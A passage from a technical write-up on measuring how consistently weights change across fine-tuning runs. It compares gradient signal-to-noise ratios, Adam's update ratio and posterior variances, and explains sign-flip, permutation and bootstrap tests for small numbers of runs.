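A weight can therefore change very consistently across runs even if its GSNR looks negligible. $N$ counts different examples, so a second pass over the same data does not increase it. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over a single pass, later examples count for less, and the effective $N$ is three-quarters of the actual number. The calculation assumes that every run draws its own data. If the runs only reshuffle one data set, most of this noise cancels and the runs will differ less than the GSNR implies.

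### How the theory did in experiments

Liu and colleagues checked the formula on the MNIST handwritten digits. They drew ten training sets, trained a small convolutional network on each, and measured how fast the losses fell on the training sets and on 10,000 test images. They compared the measured ratio with the one calculated from the gradients. They repeated this with training sets of 1,000 to 15,000 images, with eight network widths, and with up to half of the labels randomised.

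Early in training, the two ratios were nearly equal in all these settings. They diverged later but were still highly correlated after 2,500 passes over the data. This divergence is expected because the derivation assumes that training examples produce gradients like those of new examples, which stops being true as the network fits its training set. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a deeper network did not follow the formula even early in training, but the two ratios were again strongly correlated until training began to converge.

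The GSNR also changes during training. On CIFAR, its average over all weights started low, rose early and then stayed high. The share of examples whose gradients had the same sign went from about 50% to about 56%. If the gradients were normally distributed, 56% would correspond to a GSNR of about 0.023. With randomised labels, the GSNR stayed low throughout, although the network still fit the labels perfectly. A high GSNR therefore seems to reflect real patterns in the data and not just successful training.

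These experiments support the GSNR as a measure for the whole network. The generalisation ratio is a sum over all weights, so it could match the formula even if the GSNR ranked individual weights badly.

### What the gradients of one run can supply

Estimating the GSNR of each weight requires the mean and variance of its gradient over $N$ examples, all computed at the same weights. Welford's algorithm works here too, with examples in place of runs. The squared mean again contains noise, so the naive estimate is too high by about $1/N$ on average. If the true GSNR is 0.0001, the estimate would average 0.0002 with 10,000 examples and about 0.031 with a batch of 32, which is more than 300 times the true value. *COCKPIT* (Schneider, Dangel and Hennig, 2021) describes a PyTorch tool that can log the mean GSNR during training using only the gradients of the current batch. Averaging over weights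 makes the logged value steadier but does not remove the bias, so anyone who wants the true level should subtract $1/N$.

The data from one run give a much better estimate of the noise than of the signal. Ten thousand examples give $\rho_j$ to within about 1% if the gradients are normal, while the standard deviation from five runs is typically off by about a third. But the run provides only one average over its 10,000 examples from which to estimate the signal. For a weight with $r = 0.0001$, that average is typically about one standard error from zero. Even with the noise known exactly, a test at the 0.05 threshold would detect such a weight only 17% of the time.

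More examples would help, but computing gradients for another 10,000 takes about as much compute as another single-pass run on them. The gradient method saves more compute when the recipe has many passes, because one pass for gradients replaces a much longer run. So even in the ideal case, the method's main benefit is that the researcher doesn't have to estimate the noise from a handful of runs.

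### Adam's ratio

Adam already computes something similar at every step. For each weight, it keeps two moving averages, $m$ of the recent gradients and $v$ of their squares. It then subtracts $\eta\, m/\sqrt{v}$ from the weight, ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, who introduced Adam, called $m/\sqrt{v}$ a signal-to-noise ratio, as Balles and Hennig point out in *Dissecting Adam* (2018).

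Since the average square is the squared average plus the variance, $v - m^2$ estimates the variance $\sigma^2$ of the recent gradients. Balles and Hennig used this to rewrite the ratio as

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt v} = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(m)}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/m^2}}$$

The sign gives the direction, and the denominator shortens the step when the gradients are noisy. Without noise, the weight moves by the full learning rate, and if $\sigma$ is ten times $|m|$, it moves by about a tenth of that. Balles and Hennig also showed that this is close to the best way to shorten a step that uses only the sign of a noisy gradient. When $|m| = \sigma$, the best factor is 0.68 and Adam's is 0.71.

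The settings $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how far back each of the two averages reaches. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) proves that the denominator contains an exact estimate of the variance only if the two settings are equal. With unequal settings, $v - m^2$ can be negative. PyTorch's defaults are 0.9 and 0.999, and language models are often trained with 0.9 and 0.95. Orvieto and Gower trained more than 1,300 language models and found equal settings to be close to optimal, so anyone using Adam's ratio as a measurement can probably set them equal with little loss in performance.

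A larger problem is that $m$ effectively averages very few gradients. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, it is about as precise as a plain average over 19 batches. Even when a weight's gradients have no consistent direction, $m/\sqrt v$ typically has a magnitude of about 0.23.

In *The Hidden Ratio in Adam*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how $\sigma^2/m^2$ is distributed over the weights of language models during pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. After rescaling for $\beta$, the distribution barely changed between early, middle and late training. It was also close to the distribution that gradients with a mean of exactly zero would produce, which is $2/Z^2$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable.

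The weights may still have a signal. Zhou and colleagues show that the distribution looks almost the same if the mean gradient is a fifth of the noise in $m$. With independent batches, a weight like that would have an SNR across runs of about 1.5 after 1,000 steps and 4.6 after 10,000. Adam's ratio at a single step is too noisy to distinguish such a weight from one with no signal.

### How Adam moves noise-dominated weights

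Adam does not filter out noise over a whole run, even though it takes shorter steps when the gradients disagree. Suppose that $v$ stays roughly constant, the batches are independent, and a weight's mean gradient is zero. Each gradient enters the moving average $m$ many times with decreasing influence, and its influence on the weight adds up to one full gradient. After $T$ steps, noise alone has therefore moved the weight by about $\eta\sqrt T$.

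Over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, a weight that receives only noise typically ends up $32\eta$, or 0.0006, from its starting value. With a GSNR of 0.0001 and a batch size of 32, a weight's mean gradient is 0.057 times the noise of a batch. The weight therefore drifts by $57\eta$ in the direction shared across runs, while noise still typically moves it by $32\eta$, so its SNR over runs is 1.8. At any one step, $m$ has the right sign only about 60% of the time, but the total change has the right sign in 96% of runs.

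Dividing by $\sqrt v$ scales a weight's drift and noise equally, so in this approximation it doesn't change the SNR. It does affect which weights move far. A weight with tiny gradients hardly moves under plain gradient descent, but under Adam it moves as far as any other noise-dominated weight, so a large change isn't evidence that its gradients were large.

The approximation also implies that all noise-dominated weights have nearly the same standard deviation over runs. If their standard deviations were exactly equal, ranking these weights by the size of their change in one run would give the same order as ranking them by estimated SNR, so the gradient variances would add nothing. Equal standard deviations would also justify pooling the variances of many weights, as Smyth's method does. Only measurements from real runs can show how close to equal they are.

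### The posterior variance of a weight

Bayesian methods describe each weight by a probability distribution instead of a single value. IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) is an optimiser that learns a normal distribution for each weight, with a mean $\theta_j$ and a variance $V_j$. At every step, the program draws a set of weights from these distributions and computes the gradient there. From such gradients it estimates the curvature $h_j$, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weight moves. The variance is

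$$V_j = \frac{1}{\lambda\,(h_j + \kappa)}$$

where $\kappa$ is the weight decay and $\lambda$ acts as the size of the data set. A weight gets a large variance if moving it hardly affects the loss. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, found that drawing the weights and updating them adds less than 1% to the time of a training step.

A natural signal-to-noise ratio is $|\theta_j|/\sqrt{V_j}$. Cong and colleagues credit the idea of ranking weights by this ratio to Haolin Chen and Philip Garner, who used it to divide a budget of trainable weights between the parts of an adaptive version of LoRA. Cong and colleagues ranked weights by variance alone and, after training, set the 10% with the largest variance in each LoRA matrix to zero.

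A 3-billion-weight Llama model trained and pruned in this way averaged 80.8% accuracy on six sets of common-sense questions, compared with 79.5% for LoRA with AdamW, the usual form of Adam. Its calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 18.7 to 13.3 percentage points. Part of this gain comes from the optimiser, so Cong and colleagues isolated the effect of pruning by varying the share of pruned weights from 0 to 50% and comparing the results with random pruning. Removing a small share improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy, and pruning by variance consistently beat random pruning.

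So the variance identifies weights that this one model can do without, but there are several reasons to doubt that $V_j$ shows whether those weights would also vary between runs.

The variance has no fixed scale. In the earlier paper *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024) recommend making $\lambda$ as small as stable training allows, and note that results depend on $\lambda$ and on the initial variance. If the curvature estimates stayed the same, doubling $\lambda$ would raise every ratio by 41% without changing how well the runs agree.

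IVON also treats the weights as independent. Suppose the loss depends almost entirely on the sum of two weights. Changing either one alone raises the loss, so IVON gives both a small variance. But different runs could divide the same total change between the two weights in different ways.

Finally, $\theta_j$ is the weight's value, not its change. In LoRA the two are the same for the matrix $B$, which starts at zero, but an entry of $A$ includes its random starting value. With full fine-tuning, one would have to subtract the pretrained weight first, or large pretrained weights would rank at the top without having changed. In LoRA, the variances are also for the individual entries of $A$ and $B$, while comparisons between runs need the product $BA$. Cong and colleagues note that this product isn't normally distributed even if $A$ and $B$ are.

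### Five LoRA runs that score examples

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026) use several runs in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, but to choose training data. They fine-tune five LoRA adapters, each with different initial values, on the small language model GPT-2. For each training example, they record the length of its gradient in every adapter after an early pass and again after a later one. The example's score, called G-SNR, is the relative fall in the average length divided by the variance of the later length across the five adapters.

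Fine-tuning Llama 2 models on the top 5% to 15% of 52,000 instructions, ranked by G-SNR, matched or beat random selection and a competing filter in 19 of 24 comparisons judged by a language model. G-SNR is useful for selecting data, but it scores whole examples rather than individual weights. The length of a gradient combines all the weights, so two adapters could have gradients of equal length that change entirely different weights.

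The score also depends on the scale of the gradients, just as mean over variance for weights depends on the scale of the weights. To answer questions about single weights, a researcher who had trained five adapters could just compare their updates, taking the usual precautions for LoRA.

| Ratio | Signal | Noise | Calculated for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR over runs | Mean change of a weight | Spread of the final change over runs | Each weight |
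| GSNR | Mean gradient at fixed weights | Spread over training examples | Each weight |
| Adam's $m/\sqrt v$ | Mean of recent gradients | Spread over recent steps, plus the squared mean | Each weight |
| Posterior SNR | Value of a weight | Width of a distribution around one solution | Each weight |
| G-SNR | Fall in an example's gradient length | Variance of that length over five adapters | Each example |

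### Gradients change as the weights move

The GSNR describes the gradients at one point in training, but the final weight change depends on the gradients throughout training. In a simple case, a single weight $w$ starts at 0 and the loss on each example is $\tfrac12(w - x)^2$, where $x$ varies between examples with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The GSNR at the start is $0.1^2/1^2 = 0.01$. A run on 10,000 examples that trains until the loss stops falling ends at the average of their $x$ values, which has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.01 across runs. The SNR over runs is therefore 10, equal to the $\sqrt{N r}$ predicted from the GSNR at the start.

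At the end of the run, however, the gradients for the weight average to zero, so its GSNR is zero. Someone who measured it then would mistake a highly consistent change for pure noise.

The GSNR at the start of training can also be unreliable. The entries of LoRA's matrix $A$ have zero gradient at first, so their GSNR is undefined until $B$ changes. In a small two-layer network, Liu and colleagues found that the GSNR of the second layer rose substantially when they trained both layers, but fell and stayed low when they froze the first. The consistency of a weight's gradients therefore depends on how other weights have already changed.

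### Small correlations between steps add up

To get from the noise of single steps to the noise of a whole run, one has to know how the errors at different steps are related. Suppose there are $T$ steps, each with the same error variance $\tau^2$, and let $\phi$ be the average correlation between the errors at two different steps. The variance of their sum is

$$T\tau^2\,\bigl(1 + (T-1)\,\phi\bigr)$$

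With 1,000 steps and $\phi = 0$, the standard deviation of the sum is $32\tau$. An average correlation of 0.01, far too small to notice in a plot of the gradients, makes the standard deviation 3.3 times as large, while one of −0.001 makes it almost zero. Sampling batches from a fixed data set without replacement produces a correlation of almost exactly −0.001, which is how reshuffling cancels the first-order noise.

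Real training is likely to produce both positive and negative correlations. Several passes over the same data repeat the same pushes on the weights, which makes the correlation positive. The curvature of the loss has the opposite effect, because a weight that has moved too far tends to get pushed back. In all these cases the gradients could vary by the same amount within a run, while the final weight changes would vary by very different amounts across runs.

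### One run shows only one solution

Gradients from a single run can't show how a different seed would have changed the weights. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, training LoRA with 15 seeds produced nearly orthogonal updates. Each run's gradients could still have been very consistent within its own random subspace, and IVON would have placed a narrow distribution around whichever solution the run found. Neither would have revealed how much the updates differed between seeds.

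Runs can also differ in whether they succeed. *GRAIN* (2026) reports that fine-tuning with ordinary stochastic gradient descent on medical questions and school mathematics gave scores that varied strongly with the seed. In failed runs, the gradients within a batch often conflicted and largely cancelled, so the updates stayed small. The GSNR would presumably be low in such a run and higher in a successful one, so it would also vary between runs. A researcher with one successful run would not know how often the recipe fails.

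Even a ratio that repeats between seeds isn't necessarily a good guide to whether the weight changes repeat. *OpenGNS* (2026) is a data set that measures the gradient noise scale, which is the total variance of the gradient divided by its squared length. Its inverse is a GSNR for the whole model. In the one case with two seeds, a vision model, the noise scale was almost identical for both. The noise scale is therefore a reliable property of the recipe, but like the length of Altaf's updates, it can be the same in two runs whose weights change in different directions.

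### A calibration experiment

Measuring how much these problems matter in practice would take fairly little compute on a small model. The papers on these ratios tested them for other purposes, such as generalisation, optimisation and data selection. Liu and colleagues came close to the right design by training one network on ten different data sets, but they compared losses. They could have used the same runs to test whether the GSNR of each weight predicts how consistently it changes.

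A version for fine-tuning could use a language model with a few hundred million weights:

1. Draw 20 separate training samples of $N$ examples, and set aside a further large sample for measuring gradients.
2. At the starting weights, compute the mean and standard deviation of each weight's gradient on the set-aside sample. Repeat this at a few checkpoints of one run.
3. Fine-tune on each of the 20 samples, and compute $\bar d_j$ and $s_j$ for every weight.
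4. Within each matrix, sort the weights into 100 bins by their GSNR. For each bin, compute the squared SNR over runs with the pooled formula.
5. Plot this against the average of $N r_j$ in the bin.

If the points lie on the diagonal, the GSNR predicts the SNR over runs, and one run could replace several for this recipe. If they rise but miss the diagonal, the GSNR ranks weights correctly but has the wrong scale. If they form a flat line, the GSNR is useless for this purpose. The gradient sample has to be separate from the training samples, because otherwise the same examples would raise both quantities by chance.

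Correlating the SNR and the GSNR weight by weight is also useful, but noise in both will make the correlation look too low. Dividing it by the square root of the product of their reliabilities corrects for this. To get the reliability of the SNR estimates, one can correlate those from two halves of the runs and apply the Spearman–Brown formula. The same method works for the GSNR with two halves of the gradient sample. With reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.25, an observed correlation of 0.2 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.63.

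The GSNR should also have to outperform the size of each weight's change in one additional run, which is available without extra work once that run is done. Under Adam this could be hard, for the reasons given above.

The noise $s_j$ is worth comparing separately with the gradient noise $\rho_j$. With twenty runs, each $s_j$ can be estimated to within about 16%, so a relation between the two would be easy to see. Under plain gradient descent they should be proportional within a matrix, while under Adam $s_j$ should be nearly constant for noise-dominated weights. A within-run quantity that predicts $s_j$ would be useful even if the GSNR as a whole fails, because a researcher with five runs could pool weights with similar predicted noise before shrinking their variances. This should work better than pooling a whole matrix. The researcher would still have to estimate the mean changes from the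 five runs, and a calibration on one model and recipe may not carry over to another.

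## Testing consistency with permutations and the bootstrap

Noise alone can produce a positive SNR estimate, so we need a significance test to decide whether a weight has a shared part. The tests below apply to one weight or group of weights that the researcher chose before looking at the results. Searching through a billion weights requires a further correction.

### The t-test and its assumption

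The t-test assumes that the runs are independent and that each weight's changes are normally distributed across runs. Under these assumptions, a t statistic beyond ±2.78 gives a p-value below 0.05 with five runs. In the earlier example, weight A exceeds this threshold with a t of 18.4, but weight B has a t of only 0.88. The 95% interval for the shared part, $\bar d_j \pm 2.78\, s_j/\sqrt{5}$, runs from 1.78 to 2.42 for A and from −2.2 to 4.2 for B.

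The design of the runs can ensure independence, but five numbers are too few to check normality. Suppose a weight's change has no shared part and is always close to either +1 or −1, with equal probability. This could happen if training has two solutions, or if the weight moves by a single rounding step. All five changes have the same sign in 1 of 16 sets of five runs. Their standard deviation is then very small and t is very large, so the p-value is far below 0.0001 for about 6% of such weights.

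Occasional large jumps have the opposite effect, because an outlier pulls t towards 1 or −1 and can hide a real shared part. Weight A's p-value of 0.00005 therefore depends on the shape of a distribution's tail, which we can't determine from five runs.

### The sign-flip test

The sign-flip test replaces normality with a weaker assumption, symmetry. If a weight has no shared part and its noise is symmetric, a change of +3 is exactly as likely as a change of −3. Given the sizes of the five changes, all $2^5 = 32$ combinations of signs are then equally likely. For weight B, the test goes as follows:

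1. Add up the observed changes: 3 − 1 + 4 − 2 + 1 = 5.
2. Keep the sizes 3, 1, 4, 2 and 1, and compute the sum for each of the 32 combinations of signs. The sums range from −11 to 11.
3. Count the sums at least as far from zero as 5. There are 16, including the observed one.
4. Divide by 32. The p-value is 0.5, compared with 0.43 from the t-test.

The test can use the sum of the changes instead of computing t for each combination of signs. Flipping the signs of the changes doesn't alter their squares, so a larger sum always means a larger t.

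For weight A, all five changes are positive. No combination gives a larger sum, and only the all-negative one is equally far from zero, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Any five positive changes would give the same result, however similar they were. With $n$ runs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2^{1-n}$:

| Runs | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest p-value | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.031 | 0.0078 | 0.0020 | 0.0000019 |

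Five runs can never reach 0.05. Six can, but only if the weight moves in the same direction in all six.

**Testing a group of weights.** For a group, such as one matrix, the program flips the sign of a whole run at once, so all the weights in that run flip together. This preserves the correlations between them. A natural statistic is the squared length of the summed update, where $s_i$ is the sign given to run $i$ and $d_i$ is its update for the group:

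$$\Big\|\sum_i s_i d_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_i \|d_i\|^2 + 2\sum_{i<k} s_i s_k\, (d_i \cdot d_k)$$

Only the signs change from one combination to the next, so the program needs only the dot products already computed for the cross-run cosines. Suppose five updates have length 1 and every cosine between them is 0.2. The observed value is 9, while flipping one run gives 5.8 and flipping two gives 4.2. The observed value is therefore the largest, and the p-value is again 0.0625, regardless of how many weights the group has.

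The sign-flip test needs more runs than the two that were enough to measure a cosine earlier, because it does not assume that the noise is spread over many independent directions. The standard error of the cosine is small only if that assumption holds. In that case, with 10,000 effective weights, a cosine of 0.2 is about 20 standard errors from zero. But if all the noise lay along one direction, two runs with nothing in common would have a cosine of 1 or −1, with equal probability.

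The sign-flip test can give false positives when the noise is lopsided. Suppose a weight moves by +1 in 80% of runs and by −4 in the other 20%. Its average change is zero, so it has no shared part. Yet in 26% of six-run sets, all six changes are positive and the test reports a p-value of 0.031. The t-test would be no better for these sets, because six identical changes give an infinite t. A recipe that occasionally fails could produce this kind of noise.

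If each run is paired with a control run that uses the same seeds, the differences between their weight changes are symmetric under the null hypothesis, even if the changes themselves are lopsided. This is because, if the content of interest has no effect, swapping the labels "treated" and "control" within a pair reverses the sign of the difference but doesn't change the joint distribution of the two runs' weight changes.

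*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) used the test in this way to study repeated text in pretraining. In one arm, half of the training tokens came from text that the model saw twice. In the other, a third came from text that it saw four times. Both arms had the same number of training tokens, distinct tokens and repeats. There were six pairs of runs on each of three text sources, and the two runs in each pair shared data-order and initialisation seeds. Concentrating the repeats in less text raised the loss by 0.0039 bits per byte, with a 95% t interval from 0.0033 to 0.0045.

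All 18 differences were positive. Chai and Xiong averaged the three sources within each replicate and then went through all 64 sign patterns of the six averages, which gave a p-value of 0.031, the smallest possible. Flipping all 18 signs separately would have given 0.000008, but that treats results from the same replicate as independent. The t interval implies a p-value of roughly 0.00001, which relies on normality. Reporting it alongside 0.031 lets readers see how much that assumption contributes.

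### Shuffling the labels of two arms

If the treated and control runs do not share seeds, the test shuffles the labels across all the runs. Suppose one weight changes by 2.1, 1.8, 2.4 and 1.9 in four treated runs and by 1.7, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.2 in four control runs. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight runs to label "treated". The actual labels give the largest difference between the groups, and only swapping all of them gives one as large, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. If the third control run had changed the weight by 2.0 instead of 1.6, eight of the 70 choices would give a difference at least as large as the observed difference, and the p-value would be 0.11.

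With $n_1$ and $n_2$ runs in the two arms, the probability that their ranges don't overlap, in either direction, is

$$\frac{2\, n_1!\, n_2!}{(n_1+n_2)!}$$

if the labels make no difference. For arms of equal size, this is also the smallest two-sided p-value: 0.1 for three against three, 0.029 for four against four and 0.008 for five against five.

A permutation test can reach a p-value of 0.05 with four unpaired runs in each arm but not with four pairs, because the sign-flip test used for pairs allows only swaps within a pair. Pairing usually reduces the noise, but at least six pairs are needed to reach that threshold. Shuffling labels between pairs isn't strictly valid if the two runs of a pair share their seeds.

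The null hypothesis of the label test is that both arms follow the same distribution, including the same spread. A weight whose changes have the same mean but vary more in one arm also violates it. For arms with different spreads, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend Welch's t-test, which keeps the two variances separate:

$$t = \frac{\bar d_1 - \bar d_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

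For the eight runs above, t is 3.2 and the p-value is about 0.02. This test again assumes normality, and like any test it can be wrong by chance. Colas and colleagues compared two reinforcement learning algorithms that actually performed the same, using five seeds for each. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference also excluded zero.

### Drawing permutations at random

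Twenty runs have 1,048,576 sign patterns. A computer can try them all for one weight but not for a billion, so the usual approach is to draw some patterns at random. If $b$ of $w$ random patterns give a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one, it is tempting to report $b/w$. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this produces too many false positives, and recommend

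$$p = \frac{b+1}{w+1}$$

The added 1 counts the observed data as one of the patterns. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives a proof and the conditions under which this formula is exact. The formula is slightly too cautious if the same pattern can come up more than once.

This small difference matters when there are many tests. In an example from Phipson and Smyth, a researcher draws 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes, none of which has really changed. About 30 genes get $b = 0$, and $b/w$ gives them a p-value of exactly zero, which stays significant after any correction for the number of tests. With a billion null weights, the same procedure would produce about a million such zeros.

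Drawing more patterns can't make up for too few runs. Six runs have only 64 patterns, and the observed pattern and its mirror image always count toward the p-value, so even 10,000 random draws would give a p-value of about 2/64 (0.031) or more. With so few runs, it is simpler to go through every pattern. The program should treat sums that differ only by floating-point rounding as ties, since otherwise it may miss the mirror image and halve the p-value.

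### Comparing post-training with reruns

Sometimes the question is whether a fine-tuned model differs from its base by more than two fine-tunes differ from each other. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, used this comparison on Qwen3-1.7B, a language model that they trained to call functions. They compared three kinds of post-training:

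- supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with LoRA;
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), also with LoRA, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers;
- GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, applied to all the weights.

They compared the models' internal activity, not their weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits this activity into thousands of separate features, to get the same set of features for every model. On 500 text excerpts, they measured how strongly each feature in layer 14 was active together with each feature in layer 22, and listed the 10,000 strongest pairs for each model. The distance between two models is 1 minus the Jaccard overlap of their lists. A distance from the base counts as a detection if it is larger than every distance between reruns of one recipe.

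| Training | Between reruns | Between base and run | Outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

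**Supervised fine-tuning.** All the SFT models were clearly outside their band, on both Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B. (The first row includes one earlier run that didn't contribute to the band.) When Chen and colleagues raised the number of Qwen reruns from 4 to 20, all 20 distances from the base were still outside the band. Full fine-tuning gave the same result, with distances of 0.308 to 0.319 from the base and 0.095 to 0.126 between reruns.

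The effect on the model's computation was less clear. Corrupting the features specific to the SFT lists changed the fine-tuned model's output far more than corrupting random features did. But a planned test of whether these features had become particularly important in the fine-tuned model gave mixed results, so the researchers claim only a change in structure, not in mechanism.

Three of four DPO runs were outside the band at 12 steps, one at 29 and three at 60, although the average distance from the base hardly changed. The distances are so close to the edge of the band that small differences change the count. At 29 steps, the count ranged from 0 to 3 of 4 across five ways of measuring the distance. The DPO runs also all used the same data order, which leaves out one source of noise. In four new 29-step runs, each with its own data order, none was outside the band.

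In an earlier version of the analysis, the counts were 0, 2 and 4, suggesting that the effect grew with training. But the researchers had computed the base model's list on one type of graphics processor and most of the DPO models' lists on others. Computing the base list on a different type moved it by 0.037, about as far as a new seed moves a model. They recomputed every list in the table on one type and withdrew the claim that the effect grew. Fine-tuned weights can be read without running the model, but anyone who compares activations should compute them all on the same hardware.

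No GRPO model was outside its band, even though GRPO raised accuracy on function calling from 53% to about 89%. The models had clearly learned something, so the test failed to detect a real change. Combining runs of different lengths, and one with a modified reward, also makes the band wider.

### Why k reruns can't give a p-value below 1/(k + 1)

For the earlier SFT run, the distance from the base was 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns. Under a normal distribution the p-value would be extremely small, but Chen and colleagues prove that four reruns can't give a p-value below 0.2, however large the distance is. Their null hypothesis is that the base model behaves like one more rerun. Under this hypothesis, the base and the $k$ reruns are $k+1$ interchangeable models, and the test checks whether the base is further from every other model than those models are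 from each other.

At most one model can be the odd one out. Suppose that both X and Y were, and take any third model Z. Then X and Y would each be further from Z than the other, which is impossible. Each of the $k+1$ models is equally likely to be the odd one out, so the probability that the base is the odd one out is at most $1/(k+1)$. For a single run's distance from the base, the bound is $1/k$.

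Four reruns provide six pairwise distances and 20 provide 190, but the extra distances don't lower the bound on the p-value because they come from the same few runs. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 reruns. The 20 SFT reruns give a p-value of at most 1/21, or 0.048.

Comparing two recipes needs fewer runs. At 29 steps, every SFT model was further from the base than every DPO model. With four runs per recipe, permuting the recipe labels gives a p-value of 2/70, or 0.029, though Chen and colleagues chose this calculation after seeing the results. The recipes also differed in data and dropout, and SFT used a learning rate ten times higher, so the difference can't be attributed to the training objective alone.

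The sign-flip test has a different null hypothesis from the rerun-band test. It checks whether the runs moved in a shared direction from a fixed starting point, and its null hypothesis is that $\mu = 0$ and the noise is symmetric. Each run's sign can be flipped independently, so 20 runs give about a million combinations. The rerun-band test changes only which of the 21 models is labeled the base, so it has 21 possible assignments.

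The two tests can therefore disagree about the same runs. For weight updates, the average squared distances are

$$\text{base to run: } \|\mu\|^2 + \sum_j \sigma_j^2, \qquad \text{run to run: } 2\sum_j \sigma_j^2$$

A typical run is further from the base than from another run only if $\|\mu\|^2$ is larger than $\sum_j \sigma_j^2$, which means a cross-run cosine above 0.5. If the cosine is 0.2 and each update has length 1, the runs are 1.26 apart and only 1 from the base. The base is then well inside the band, even though the runs share a fifth of their squared length and six such runs could pass the sign-flip test.

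Treating the base as another rerun makes little sense for weights, because every run starts from the base's exact weights. It makes more sense for lists of feature pairs, where even changing the processor gave the base a noticeably different list. Chen and colleagues call the null a modelling choice and note that a result inside the band can't rule out a change that all the runs share.

### Resampling runs with the bootstrap

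The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of an average, or of a more complicated quantity, by treating the observed runs as the whole population. With five runs, we draw five at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. We compute the average of the draw and repeat the process thousands of times. The range containing the middle 95% of these averages is the percentile interval.

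Five runs are too few for this to work well. There are only 126 distinct resamples, however many times the program draws. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains why percentile intervals are too narrow in small samples. The spread of the resampled averages is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, which is 0.89 for five runs. The interval also behaves as if the standard deviation were known exactly, so it extends about 1.96 standard errors instead of 2.78. Compared with the t interval, its width is roughly

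$$0.89 \times \frac{1.96}{2.78} \approx 0.63$$

For weight A, this gives about ±0.20 instead of ±0.32. If the changes are normally distributed, an interval this narrow contains the true value only about 85% of the time.

If all five changes have the same sign, every resampled average has that sign too, and the interval can't include zero. When noise is symmetric, about 1 in 16 weights with no shared part will have five matching signs by chance. The sign-flip test gives weights with five matching signs a p-value of 0.0625, which is not significant at 0.05.

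Bootstrapping inflates the average cosine between runs, because a resample often contains the same run twice and the cosine of a run with itself is 1. With five runs, a fifth of the pairs in a typical resample are duplicates, which would raise the average cosine from 0.2 to 0.36, for example. Leaving out one run at a time and recomputing the average from the rest avoids this.

### Resampling runs and test items together

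Weights can be compared directly, but measurements of activations or behaviour also depend on the test inputs, so their uncertainty comes from both the runs and the inputs. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, developed a bootstrap that accounts for both and tried it on 25 versions of BERT that they had pretrained with different seeds.

In each round, the Multi-Bootstrap draws seeds and test items separately, both with replacement, and averages the results of the chosen models on the chosen items. If two arms share seeds, it uses the same draw of seeds for both; otherwise, it draws a set for each. Both arms always use the same test items.

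The researchers used it to study gender bias, which they measured as a correlation between the models' behaviour and real employment figures across 60 occupations. They compared two ways of training on sentences with swapped pronouns. Continuing the training of existing models gave an average correlation of 0.256, and training new models from scratch gave 0.192. The p-value for the difference depended on what the program resampled:

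| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Seeds and occupations | 0.132 |

Resampling only the seeds treats the 60 occupations as the only ones of interest. A researcher who did this would report a clear effect, but the evidence that the effect extends to other occupations is weak.

Some designs have one source of randomness nested inside another. When each pretrained model has several fine-tunes, Sellam and colleagues resample the pretrained models and average over all the fine-tunes of each. The same approach works for LoRA runs that share an initial matrix $A$. If five runs use one draw of $A$ and five use another, the ten runs provide only two independent units for a claim about all possible draws.

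### What counts as a replicate

Each of these tests treats the units that it flips, shuffles or resamples as independent. If those units are weights, layers or checkpoints from a single run, the test can't show what another run would do, however many units there are, because the same seed affected all of them.

Correlations between weights can make the error large. Suppose the run-specific parts of a million weights have an average correlation of 0.01. If they were independent, their average would have a standard error of a thousandth of one weight's standard deviation. With the correlation, the standard error is about a tenth, a hundred times larger. Geneticists face the same choice between permuting genes and permuting samples, and Phipson and Smyth recommend permuting samples because genes usually aren't independent.

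Resampling layers is no better, because the resulting intervals leave out the variation between training runs, as Altaf cautions. In one comparison, the stable rank of the preference-training update, as a fraction of its maximum, was 0.002 higher when half of the labels were swapped, with a layer interval from just above 0 to 0.004. Repeating the run with real labels and a new seed changed the stable rank by 0.001. This suggests that much of the difference could be due to the seed, even though the interval excludes zero, though one repeat is too few for a test.

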